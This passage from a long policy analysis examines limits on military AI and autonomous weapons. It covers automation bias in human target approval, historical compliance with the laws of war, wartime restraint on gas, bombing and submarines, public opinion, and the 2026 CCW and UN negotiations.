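| China's definition | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted unless the drones also kill indiscriminately and learn unpredictably |

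### What human approval achieves

A rule that a person must approve every target would avoid many of these disputes. But people often accept a machine's suggestion even when they have good reason to doubt it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested how readily people defer to a machine when deciding whether to kill in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). In two experiments, more than 500 people acted as drone operators. They saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to say from memory whether an unmarked image showed an enemy or a civilian. A robot gave its own answer, and the participants could change theirs before deciding whether to fire. They were not told that the robot's answers were random. When the robot disagreed with them, they reversed their answers 58 per cent of the time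 in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second, which made them considerably less accurate.

Suppose software proposes 100 targets, ten of them mistakes, and an officer working alone would recognise seven of the ten. If the officer defers to the software in two-thirds of those seven cases, requiring the officer's approval prevents only two or three mistakes. Real officers might do better, since the participants were not soldiers and saw each image only briefly. They might also do worse, because military software is usually right, which gives them more reason to trust it.

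A little training may not solve the problem. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among people who knew more. If soldiers are similar, a short course on AI could make them trust it more than they should.

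People can also miss what an automated aid fails to report. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students without an automated aid noticed 97 per cent of a set of events. Students whose aid failed to report those events noticed only 59 per cent, although their instruments showed the same information. An officer reviewing a target might similarly overlook a school next to it because the software had not marked the school.

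During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the system operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software.

One remedy is to have people judge a target before they see the machine's answer. Ujué Agudo and colleagues found in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024) that people judging criminal defendants were less accurate when they received wrong AI advice, especially if they saw it before forming their own view. But Holbrook's participants judged first and still changed their minds. An officer probably also needs time, a separate source of information and freedom to reject the software's advice without penalty.

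Armies do not reliably provide such conditions even when their policies recommend them. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office published a survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements did not match the department's non-binding principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage and might still improve.

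### Five candidate limits

The table compares five limits by the properties that would help rivals to keep them.

| Limit | All-or-nothing? | Visible to an opponent? | Precedent | Similar cost to both sides? | Could it survive an accidental breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human decides on any nuclear use | Yes for the decision, no for warning and advice | No | Strong: joint statements by nuclear powers | Mostly, but higher for a state that fears losing its leaders | Very unlikely after a launch |
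| No autonomous attack on people | Mostly, but people in vehicles are a difficult case | The victims are visible, but how the weapon chose them is not | Moderate: the landmine ban | No, higher for an army short of soldiers | Possibly, if the breach is isolated and the owner can explain it |
| A human approves every target | On paper | Rarely | Weak: national practice | No, higher for an army whose enemy jams its radio links | Only with good records |
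| AI alone starts no major military operation | No, because "major" is vague | The operation is visible, but who decided on it is not | Weak: Bessent's account of Shenzhen | Probably | Possibly, if leaders can stop it quickly |
| Numerical limits on area, time or weapons | No | Areas and large vehicles are, but time limits often are not | Strong for numbers of weapons, weaker for area and time | Negotiable | Yes, if the excess is small |

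The ban on autonomous attacks on people is probably the clearest of the conventional limits. The 1997 landmine treaty made a similar distinction, banning anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines. It is an imperfect precedent because the United States, Russia and China never joined and five European states bordering Russia have recently withdrawn. The ban on autonomous attacks would also need a rule for vehicles carrying people, such as a truck full of soldiers. If weapons could attack any vehicle, an army might treat a soldier on a motorcycle as a vehicle.

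An opponent could sometimes infer that a drone was choosing people by itself. If an army jammed every radio link in an area and drones still chased individual soldiers there, remote pilots would probably not be flying them, unless the drones trailed fibre-optic cables, as some in Ukraine do. Such evidence would be patchy, but an opponent could usually get even less evidence about whether an officer had approved a tank as a target.

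A rule requiring a human to approve every target is simple to state, but armies would insist on an exception for missile defence. They would then argue over whether the exception covered drones attacking a ship, a supply convoy or a trench. Confining the rule to major operations avoids that dispute but permits nearly all the uses that worry campaigners. An automated exchange of fire between two patrols could also become a major operation before anyone had decided to start one.

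Numerical limits stand out least, but they can still prevent a good deal of harm. Suppose that two civilian vehicles resembling a target appear in each square kilometre every hour, and a drone mistakes 1 per cent of them for targets. A search of 10 square kilometres for one hour would produce an average of

10 × 1 × 2 × 0.01 = 0.2

mistaken attacks. A search of 40 square kilometres for six hours would produce 4.8. There is a precedent for a time limit in the 1907 rules on sea mines, which allowed unanchored mines at most an hour to become harmless. Such limits would work best as detailed rules supporting a simpler prohibition.

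### Why the nuclear limit has drawn agreement

The decision to use nuclear weapons is rare and belongs to very few people, who do not want to hand it to a machine. The limit on automating it is also the same whether a country has hundreds of warheads or thousands. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised human involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The later US–China statement covers only the decision itself. Russia is not a party to either. Opponents can hardly verify that a state keeps this limit, but this matters less than it would for drones because each government has its own reasons to comply.

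A promise not to automate nuclear retaliation would change little in present policy, but it could matter later because some people have wanted more automation. Soviet planners considered a fully automatic retaliation system before settling on Perimeter, which kept duty officers in a bunker. In a 2019 article, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States consider an AI-based system for an automatic response, because new missiles were leaving leaders too little time. If warning times keep shrinking, more officials may find this attractive, and their opponents could cite a public promise against it.

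The objection that the limit omits warning and advice is more serious. Suppose that the chance of a real nuclear attack on a given day is one in 100,000. An AI warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. When the alarm sounds, the chance that an attack is under way is

0.00001 × 0.99 / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.09.

About 10 out of 11 alarms would therefore be false, even though the system seems extremely accurate. A president who knew only that it detected 99 per cent of attacks might order retaliation, and a human would still have made the decision.

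If a second system with the same error rates also sounded an alarm, and the two failed independently, the chance of a real attack would rise to about 99.9 per cent. But if one AI model processed both the satellite and radar data, a single fault could cause both alarms, and the second would add little evidence of an attack. The figures are invented, but they suggest that keeping one source of warning independent of AI could matter more than another promise about the final decision.

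Extending the limit to warning and advice would make it less clear. Computers have helped process warning data for decades, so a ban on AI in early warning would need a definition of AI. A ban on AI advice would need a rule on whether weather forecasts count. American legislators also face the choice of how far to extend the limit. The Senate committee's bill would ban using AI to decide on a nuclear launch, but the committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting.

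### Whether vague words can gain meaning

Supporters of flexible terms reply that vague wording lets states sign now and settle the meaning later through practice. This has sometimes worked. American and Soviet naval officers, for example, used the yearly meetings under their agreement on incidents at sea to work out what "well clear" meant.

Weak commitments have also become stronger. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, a political agreement among European and North American states, called for 21 days' notice of military manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops and left it to each state to decide whether to invite observers. The same states lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops at Stockholm in 1986 and accepted inspections they could not refuse. They had kept meeting, they could observe each other's manoeuvres, and the new Soviet leadership wanted an agreement.

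In other cases governments have interpreted unclear words to suit themselves. The 1925 ban on poison gas did not settle whether it covered tear gas. Britain said in 1930 that it did, but the United States disagreed and used tear gas in Vietnam. The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibited it as a method of warfare in 1993. In 1985 the Reagan administration decided that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed tests of space-based defences using new technologies, although earlier administrations had read it more strictly. Congress resisted, and the Clinton administration returned to the stricter reading in 1993.

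Vague terms seem to gain a shared meaning when states can see each other's conduct, discuss actual cases and still want the limit. The first two conditions are mostly missing for human control. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had been through the directive's review, so other governments could not learn from those decisions what the United States considered appropriate. Just Security recommends that the Pentagon clarify how its definitions apply to current weapons. If the United States and China both did this, they could compare their answers on a case like the scattered tank formation and find out whether they meant the same thing by human control.

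## Whether restraint lasts in war

Two governments may agree on exactly what a limit means and still abandon it once they are fighting, when breaking it could save their soldiers or win a battle. The broadest evidence on how often this happens comes from the political scientist James Morrow, who studied compliance with the laws of war. *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow 2009) starts from the fact that nobody can force a state at war to obey the law, so a treaty has to work through reciprocity.

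### Ninety years of wars between states

Morrow took a standard list of wars between states, from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991, and divided each war into pairs of states that fought each other. Morrow and a team of assistants then judged how each state had treated the other on nine issues: prisoners, civilians, the wounded, cultural property, aerial bombing, chemical and biological weapons, conduct at sea, ceasefires and declarations of war. France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War and Germany's treatment of French prisoners count as separate cases.

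The team scored how serious and frequent the violations were, and Morrow combined the scores into four levels of compliance. Excluding declarations of war, 947 cases had historical evidence. States complied fully in 41 per cent and committed only minor or infrequent violations in 32 per cent. Compliance was low in 21 per cent, and in the remaining 6 per cent states largely ignored the rules.

Enemies tended to behave alike. When one side complied fully, the other did so too in 69 per cent of cases and fell to one of the two lowest levels of compliance in only 4 per cent. When one side ignored the rules, the other complied fully in 3 per cent of cases and fell to the two lowest levels in 60 per cent. This pattern could arise without reciprocity, since a desperate war may make both sides behave worse. The timing of violations is better evidence of reciprocity. Once one side had broken a rule,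 the estimated chance that the other would break it within five days was about five in six. Morrow cautions that the dates do not prove that the second violation was a reply to the first.

After allowing for some issues being harder than others, Morrow finds that states were somewhat more likely to comply fully when both sides had ratified the latest treaty on the issue, and that they responded to violations 28 to 162 per cent more strongly. Without that adjustment, states complied fully in 42 per cent of cases in which both had ratified and in 39 per cent of the others. Compliance was worst when only one side had ratified. Democracies complied better with treaties they had ratified, but they had the worst record of all where they had not, partly because they carried out most of the major bombing campaigns and no treaty on bombing ever came into force.

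These results suggest that legal status matters in some cases. Ratification by one side did little to restrain most states, but ratification by both made reciprocity work better. Morrow's draft is less clear on whether precise rules help. It reports in one place that legal clarity had little effect on how strongly states responded to violations, and in another that states responded more strongly to clear violations.

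Compliance depended on the issue at least as much as on reciprocity. States had the best record on chemical and biological weapons and the worst on the treatment of civilians. Morrow attributes this to how easily individuals can break a rule on their own. Soldiers cannot use gas unless their commanders issue it, but any armed soldier can shoot a civilian or a prisoner. When such killings are common, the other side cannot easily tell whether its enemy has abandoned the rule or lost control of some troops. The worst violations were still usually deliberate. Where state policy was behind the violations, 58 per cent of cases fell into the two lowest levels of compliance, compared with 33 per cent where individuals were responsible.

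States that broke a rule tended to do so early. The daily risk of a first violation fell by more than half in the first month of a war. Some risk remained, however, and after six months the chance that a given state had broken a given rule was over 30 per cent. If two enemies behaved independently, the chance that both were still complying would be at most 49 per cent (0.7 × 0.7). Because one side's violation usually leads the other to violate the rule too, the true figure is probably higher, but it cannot exceed 70 per cent.

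Morrow also examined 17 cases in which a state committed serious violations surprisingly early. In at least 11 of them, breaking the rule favoured that state even if its enemy retaliated. Italy, for example, could bomb Ethiopian civilians because Ethiopia had too few aircraft to retaliate. Restraint by one side alone was rare. When one state complied well and its enemy did not, the complying state usually lacked the means to retaliate, and Morrow found only seven cases in which it seemed to have chosen not to.

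When one limit broke down, the others did not usually all break down too. Morrow found little sign that states answered a violation on one issue with violations on another. The war in Ukraine seems to fit this pattern, since Russia and Ukraine have kept exchanging prisoners despite continued attacks on cities and power stations.

Adam Chilton, a law professor who reviewed Morrow's finished book in *Gaming the Laws of War*, doubts how far its findings apply today. He points out that Morrow studied only wars between states, while most recent wars have been within them. Almost every state has now ratified the 1949 Geneva Conventions, so it is hard to tell from ratification which states mean to comply.

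Chilton also recounts what the book treats as a clear example of reciprocity. In the Second World War, about 4 per cent of Germany's Western prisoners died, compared with 57 per cent of its prisoners from the Soviet Union, which had not ratified the relevant treaty. But Nazi leaders regarded the war in the east as a racial war of extermination, and they might well have treated Soviet prisoners the same way even if Moscow had ratified it.

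### Gas, bombs and submarines

Britain and Germany began the Second World War with limits on three weapons and kept only one of those limits. Comparing the three cases can help show how a limit holds or collapses, which averages of this kind cannot.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas but not its possession. Britain, France, Germany and the Soviet Union had all ratified it, and all but Germany had reserved the right to retaliate in kind. None could see the others' stockpiles. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies knew nothing about, and German experts wrongly suspected the Allies of having them too. A gas attack would have been much harder to hide than a stockpile, because it would have injured people and left residue on the ground.

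An accident tested the restraint on gas warfare in December 1943, when German aircraft bombed the Italian port of Bari and destroyed an American ship that was secretly carrying mustard bombs. The mustard agent injured more than 600 Allied servicemen and sailors, over 80 of whom died. Doctors did not know at first what had hurt them and could not rule out a German gas attack. Divers then recovered part of an American bomb casing from the harbour, which pointed to the ship's cargo as the source. The Allies kept the disaster quiet, and neither side began using gas.

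Gas was also less useful than it had been in the trenches, because troops now had masks and contaminated ground would have slowed an advancing army. But it became more valuable to a desperate government. In 1940 Britain prepared to spray mustard agent on German troops if they landed, and in July 1944 Winston Churchill asked the chiefs of staff to consider gassing German cities in retaliation for flying bombs. Germany never invaded, and the chiefs advised against using gas. Restraint did not protect people who could not retaliate. Japan used gas extensively in China, which Morrow notes had no chemical weapons of its own, and Germany murdered prisoners with gas in its extermination camps.

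The rule on bombing cities was much weaker. The Hague rules of 1907 forbade attacks on undefended towns, but states had never adopted a treaty written for air war. On the first day of the war, President Franklin Roosevelt asked the belligerents not to bomb civilians, and Britain, France and Germany agreed, provided their enemies did the same. Germany bombed Warsaw that month and Rotterdam in May 1940. The day after Rotterdam, Britain authorised raids on industrial targets in the Ruhr. Even so, neither Britain nor Germany had yet made the other's cities its main target.

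Britain and Germany could each see where the other's bombs fell but not where the crews had aimed. On the night of 24 August 1940, German aircraft bombed central London, apparently because crews had missed their targets to the east. Britain bombed Berlin the following night. After several more British raids, Adolf Hitler publicly promised to destroy British cities, and Germany began mass attacks on London on 7 September.

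The accident probably sped up the escalation, but Britain had another reason to bomb cities. After the fall of France it had few other ways to attack Germany. Its bombers suffered heavy losses by day, and at night they could hit cities but could not find small targets. The Butt Report, a British study of aerial photographs, found in August 1941 that only about a third of the crews that reported attacking their targets had come within five miles of them. In February 1942 the British air staff ordered Bomber Command to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers.

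The rule for submarines was the most detailed of the three. The London Protocol of 1936 forbade them to sink a merchant ship before its passengers and crew had reached safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. Germany had accepted the protocol, and its captains had orders to obey it when the war began. But within hours of Britain's declaration of war, the German submarine U-30 sank the British liner *Athenia*, killing more than 100 people. Its captain had apparently mistaken the liner for an armed warship. Germany denied responsibility, and Britain concluded that Germany had already abandoned the rule.

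Here too, an enemy could see the sinking but not what the captain had seen or been told to do. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio. These precautions were reasonable, but they made it far more dangerous for a submarine to surface and give a warning. Germany gave its captains more freedom within weeks, and in August 1940 it declared a zone around Britain where they could sink ships without warning. By then the conquest of France had given German submarines Atlantic ports, and Britain's dependence on imports made merchant ships very valuable targets.

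Other navies abandoned the rule too. Britain ordered its submarines to sink ships on sight in the Skagerrak, between Denmark and Norway, in May 1940. The United States ordered unrestricted attacks on Japanese shipping within hours of Pearl Harbor. Morrow regards this as a case where breaking the rule brought a large strategic advantage, since Japan did not use its submarines against Allied merchant ships in return. After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal cited the British order and American practice when it declined to base Admiral Karl Dönitz's sentence on breaches of submarine law.

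### What armed forces had prepared to do

Of the three limits, only the one on gas survived. Written law does not explain this, because the submarine rule was specific and accepted by both navies, and would have lasted longest if law had determined the outcome. Reciprocity explains more, but it does not fully explain why only the gas limit survived, since fear of retaliation and mistakes were present in all three cases.

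In *Cooperation under Fire*, Jeffrey Legro (1995) offers a rival explanation based on the culture of military organisations, meaning their shared beliefs about how to fight and win. These beliefs determine what a force buys and practises, which plans it has ready and what advice it gives political leaders. A government may want restraint, but if its air force has prepared only to bomb cities, the government will have few other options in a crisis.

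| Weapon | Written rule in 1939 | Military culture, on Legro's account | Result between Britain and Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison gas | Treaty ban on use | Neither army wanted to fight with it | The limit held |
| City bombing | General rules and conditional promises | Central to British air doctrine, less so to German | Both abandoned the limit, with Britain readier to widen the war |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | Detailed treaty rule | Central to the German submarine force; the British navy favoured battleships | Germany abandoned the limit first |

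Culture also affects what happens after an accident. Wikisum's *Military culture and inadvertent escalation in World War II*, a set of notes on a 1994 article by Legro, summarises the argument that a military will seize on an accident that leads towards the kind of war it already wants to fight. The British air force had prepared for years to bomb Germany, so the bombs on London gave it an opportunity. Few senior officers on either side wanted a gas war, and the disaster at Bari did not lead to one.

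The American submarine campaign is harder for Legro to explain. Before Pearl Harbor, the US Navy had trained its submarines mainly to scout for the fleet and attack warships, but it switched at once to sinking merchant ships and later became very good at it. The British plan to use gas on the beaches also suggests that an army will use a weapon it dislikes if the alternative is defeat. Culture is also partly a product of circumstances, since a navy facing an island that depends on imports has an obvious reason to develop a culture of attacking merchant ships.

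Morrow (2014), in *Assessing Variation across Issues*, accepts much of Legro's argument but thinks that law influences how military practices develop. The ban on gas could have worked this way. An officer in the 1930s had little reason to build a career around a weapon that the government had promised not to use first, so fewer officers were pressing for it when war came. If so, law and culture are largely compatible explanations, but law has most of its effect years before the fighting starts.

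Applying Legro's theory to AI means looking at how militaries train and whom they promote. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, which emphasises speed and includes a board for waiving internal rules, is the sort of evidence Legro would look for, provided that units change how they train. An army that rehearses every attack with its radio links jammed, and relies on autonomous drones to get through, will have no practised way of fighting if its government later insists on human approval. It would have one if it also trained crews to control drones through fibre-optic cables, or to call off an attack when the link fails.

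The new drone forces could come to favour restraint or oppose it. Ukraine made its uncrewed forces a separate branch of the military in 2024, and Russia has since created one of its own. Such a branch will probably argue for more drones. But skilled pilots are central to both forces, and they may not want to be replaced by software, just as battleship admirals did not want to be replaced by submarines. Legro's theory would predict more restraint where pilots run the drone force than where software engineers do.

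### AI in current wars

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) describes military AI as "a fixture of modern military conflict". That is fair in general, but the evidence for particular uses varies widely. Much of it comes from manufacturers, who want sales, or from armies at war, which have reasons both to boast and to conceal.

| War | Well supported | Reported or disputed |
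|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Drones with software that follows a target after a pilot has chosen it, even if the radio link fails | Drones that search for and choose targets without an operator, such as Russia's V2U |
| Gaza | Israeli software that proposes targets, which the army has acknowledged | How far the Lavender system marked individual people for attack, and how carefully officers checked |
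| Iran, 2026 | American AI targeting software in military service | That AI-based selection let the United States hit an unprecedented number of targets in a short time |

In Ukraine, the military value of autonomy has risen as jamming has spread. Kateryna Bondar reported in a 2025 study for CSIS that software guiding a drone through the last part of its flight could raise the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At those rates, an army that needed five to ten drones to hit one target would need only one or two. These figures depend heavily on conditions and may be optimistic, but even half that advantage would be difficult to give up during a war.

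In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* quoted intelligence officers who said that the Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Both sides accept that software was involved and that a person gave formal approval, but they disagree about how much the software determined and how much thought the person gave to the approval.

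Jungherr and colleagues rely on press reports about the strikes on Iran, and note that reports of civilian casualties added to concern about the software. Old intelligence, a commander's decision or a bomb that missed could also have caused those casualties, so they do not by themselves show that AI chose the wrong targets.

None of these wars has produced a clear case of one side visibly holding back on autonomy and the other responding in kind. Russia and Ukraine have instead engaged in an arms race, each answering the other's jamming with fibre-optic cables and more autonomous guidance. Volodymyr Zelensky, the Ukrainian president, asked the UN General Assembly in September 2025 for global rules on AI in weapons, but did not offer to limit Ukraine's own drones if Russia limited its. The two countries tried a short mutual halt to strikes on energy facilities that year, but it restricted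 what they attacked, not how their weapons worked, and each soon accused the other of breaking it.

Gaza and Iran are poor tests of reciprocity. Hamas had no comparable targeting system that it could refrain from using, and people on the ground in Iran could hardly tell whether a person or a program had picked the building that was hit. The lack of restraint in these wars is therefore weaker evidence against Morrow's theory than it may seem. It better supports his finding that states rarely restrain themselves unilaterally when they see an advantage and expect no retaliation in kind.

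### What the public would accept

Public opinion might restrain a democracy even if its enemy could not do so. In most surveys, more people oppose than support weapons that choose their own targets. But this restraint would still depend on reciprocity if people stopped objecting once an adversary had such weapons.

Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, gave Americans different information before asking for their views on autonomous weapons. People were significantly more willing to develop the weapons if they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so. They were also more willing to use them to protect American troops. In a talk reported by The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Horowitz said that moral qualms disappeared once people heard that adversaries were already deploying the technology.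 The experiment used a convenience sample, as Horowitz (2016) acknowledges in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, so its percentages do not describe the American public.

A 2025 Gallup poll found the same tendency. In it, 48 per cent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 per cent supported it, but opinion changed when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was developing them (Axios, *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*, 2025).

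Newer experiments suggest that people also care a lot about mistakes. *Algorithmic Aversion?* gave each of 999 Americans one of five versions of a story in which a commander on a UN-mandated mission chooses between a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one. Most people disliked the autonomous drone at first. Support for it rose quickly when they read that it was even slightly less likely to hit the wrong target. Telling them that a military officer would be responsible for any deaths made no clear difference.

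Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, ran a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about mistakes had similar effects in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. The experiment varied who the enemy was, not whether the enemy had autonomous weapons, so this result does not contradict Horowitz.

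In the largest recent survey, conducted in January 2026, Jungherr and colleagues asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. People who saw AI in general as beneficial were the most likely to support its military use, followed by those with hawkish views. In Europe, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive, as one would expect if many see military AI as a response to a threat. The survey was not an experiment on reciprocity.

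These results suggest that the public would allow a government to answer a rival's autonomous weapons with its own. They are much weaker evidence on whether people would punish a leader who broke a limit that the enemy was keeping, which matters more for restraint. Chilton's *The Laws of War and Public Opinion* comes closer to that question. Its experiment on the existing laws of war found qualified support for the idea that democracies may comply when they expect the other side to comply. Public opinion is also only one influence on leaders, and probably a weak one when a weapon's autonomy is secret.

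### When the limit is in the software

Sceptics can object that gas, bombs and submarines were visible weapons, whereas two drones that look identical may differ in their code. This is a strong objection to the comparison with gas, but a weaker one to the comparisons with bombing and submarines, because the intent behind those attacks was also hard to see. When the *Athenia* was sunk, the British could not see the U-boat captain's orders, and nobody on the ground in London could tell whether bombs had fallen there because of a navigation error or a change of policy. A drone that kills the wrong person creates the same uncertainty. If anything, limits on autonomy resemble the limits on bombing and submarines, which collapsed, more than the limit on gas, which held.

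Reciprocity can sustain a limit during a war only if each side can observe whether the other is complying, as with a ban on drones entering a particular area. It cannot sustain a rule about how carefully officers approve targets, because checking compliance would require the enemy's logs, and an army that suspects cheating in the middle of a war is unlikely to wait for them.

Central control may survive better than visibility. Gas was easy to restrain partly because headquarters kept it locked away. An army could do something similar with software by building drones whose autonomous mode needs a key that only senior commanders hold. Accidental breaches would then be rarer, and the enemy could more safely assume that a breach was deliberate. But many units in Ukraine assemble and modify their own drones. If a platoon can download a program that hunts people, the limit will be more like the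 rule against shooting prisoners, which individual soldiers can break. Morrow's record suggests that such a limit will hold much less well.

Software could also let a whole fleet break a limit on the first day of a war, when the risk of a first violation was highest in Morrow's data, and let a rival respond almost as fast. That would leave less time to discover that the first strike was a mistake. Investigators at Bari needed time to find the bomb casing, but two fleets programmed to retaliate in kind would not wait for such evidence.

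Legro's mechanism depends least on what the enemy can see. Officers know what their own force has trained to do, even if outsiders don't, and a force without the plans, habits or equipment for autonomous killing would need time to adopt it. The American submarine campaign shows that this delay can be short when the weapon is already in service. An army that stores fully autonomous drones for emergencies and has practised with them keeps nearly all of its ability to use them.

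## Whether the strongest military powers must take part

In the wars Morrow studied, compliance was worst when only one side had ratified a treaty. This is a strong reason to include the United States, Russia and China in any agreement on autonomous weapons. All three belong to the CCW, but its consensus rule lets each of them block an agreement. Governments that want binding rules can keep seeking the powers' consent, write a treaty without them, or hope that two or three of them reach a separate deal.

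### Twelve years in Geneva

CCW members held informal meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and then set up the expert group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 they adopted eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies to the weapons and that people remain accountable for using them, but the principles do not forbid any weapon. Members found it harder to agree on human control. Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* reports that Russia and the United States objected to references to it at an earlier session of the group.

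In December 2021 the group could not agree on any recommendations for that month's review conference. Acheson (2021), in *CCW Report, Vol. 9, No. 9*, blamed the states developing the weapons and "the tyranny of consensus". Work on a text went better after 2023, under a Dutch chair. By September 2025, 42 countries considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

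The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, after the cuts that disappointed campaigners. The report leaves out weapons for which a person decides the specific target and timing of the attack. It also affirms that responsibility cannot pass to a machine, as members had already agreed in 2019.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Governments came to the Seventh Review Conference in November with different plans for the next mandate. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days a year and a draft by 2028.

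The United States wanted a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029. It argued in a working paper that states could easily update such a document and apply it without waiting for ratification. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, summarises these papers and the final document.

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the conference never adopted one. Early in the week, a clear majority still backed a protocol by 2028. Løvold followed what happened to the wording after that.

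| When | Wording under discussion | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 | |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" | Every operative part was in dispute |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" | Much of the task became specifying existing law |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | A protocol was no longer the expected result |
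| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | The legal status was left open |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | "Negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" disappeared |

Russia reportedly objected to the last two phrases cut from the text, and its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The United States resisted binding rules and, with Russia, helped weaken the text during the week.

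Dropping the word "negotiate" may matter less than dropping "protocol". In 2019 Russia itself sponsored a General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the convention as a binding treaty in 2024. States can therefore reach a treaty without the word "negotiate" if they name a treaty as the goal, which they did not do in Geneva.

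The expert group will meet for ten days in 2027 and ten in 2028, starting on 1 March 2027. It must set out how humanitarian law applies to the weapons, consider whether the law needs further development, and report to the members in 2028. The report must include a recommendation on whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. But the group has to adopt its report by consensus, so a state that opposes a protocol can also block the recommendation.

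Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026) reports that the Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome a significant step forward. Switzerland had presided over the conference, so it had some reason to present it as a success. The ICRC regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026). Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots warned that delay puts civilians at risk, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, called the result "an empty agreement".

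Earlier mandates give the Swiss view some support. In 2021 members told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument", and now they want the instrument itself. The task has become more definite over five years, but any state can still block the result.

### What a yes vote means

The UN General Assembly adopts resolutions by majority vote, so no single state can block one. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member, has voted on autonomous weapons each autumn since 2023.

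| Year | Yes | No | Abstentions | What the resolution sought | Opposed, among the US, Russia, China, India and Israel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report on states' views | Russia, India |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Consultations in New York | Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the expert group's text, with a view to negotiations | US, Russia, Israel |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations on "an instrument" in the CCW | US, Russia, Israel |

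The counts come from a United Nations press release for 2023, Human Rights Watch (2024), Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, and Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

The United States voted yes in 2023 and 2024 and has voted no since Trump returned to office. It made the same change in 2025 on a separate resolution about military AI, warning that the text could lead to global governance of the subject, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. China abstained in 2023 and 2026. Israel abstained in 2023 and later voted no. India has not voted no since 2023.

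Small changes in the totals mean little. The 2023 resolution won 164 votes in committee but only 152 in the full Assembly two months later. In 2024 the number rose from 161 in committee to 166 in the full Assembly, as *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* explains. But the resolutions' demands have become stronger, so steady support from about 160 states does show some progress.

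But a state can vote yes without committing to join a binding treaty. Even the 2026 resolution called only for "an instrument", which could be a set of guidelines. The United States voted yes twice while opposing new binding law. Japan supported the 2023 resolution but told the UN in May 2024 that it wanted effective rules instead of legally binding ones.

Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states at the November conference that supported a binding instrument or were, in JURIST's words, "open to negotiating" one. At least 65 of the 163 yes votes therefore came from other states, and some of the 98 had committed only to talks.

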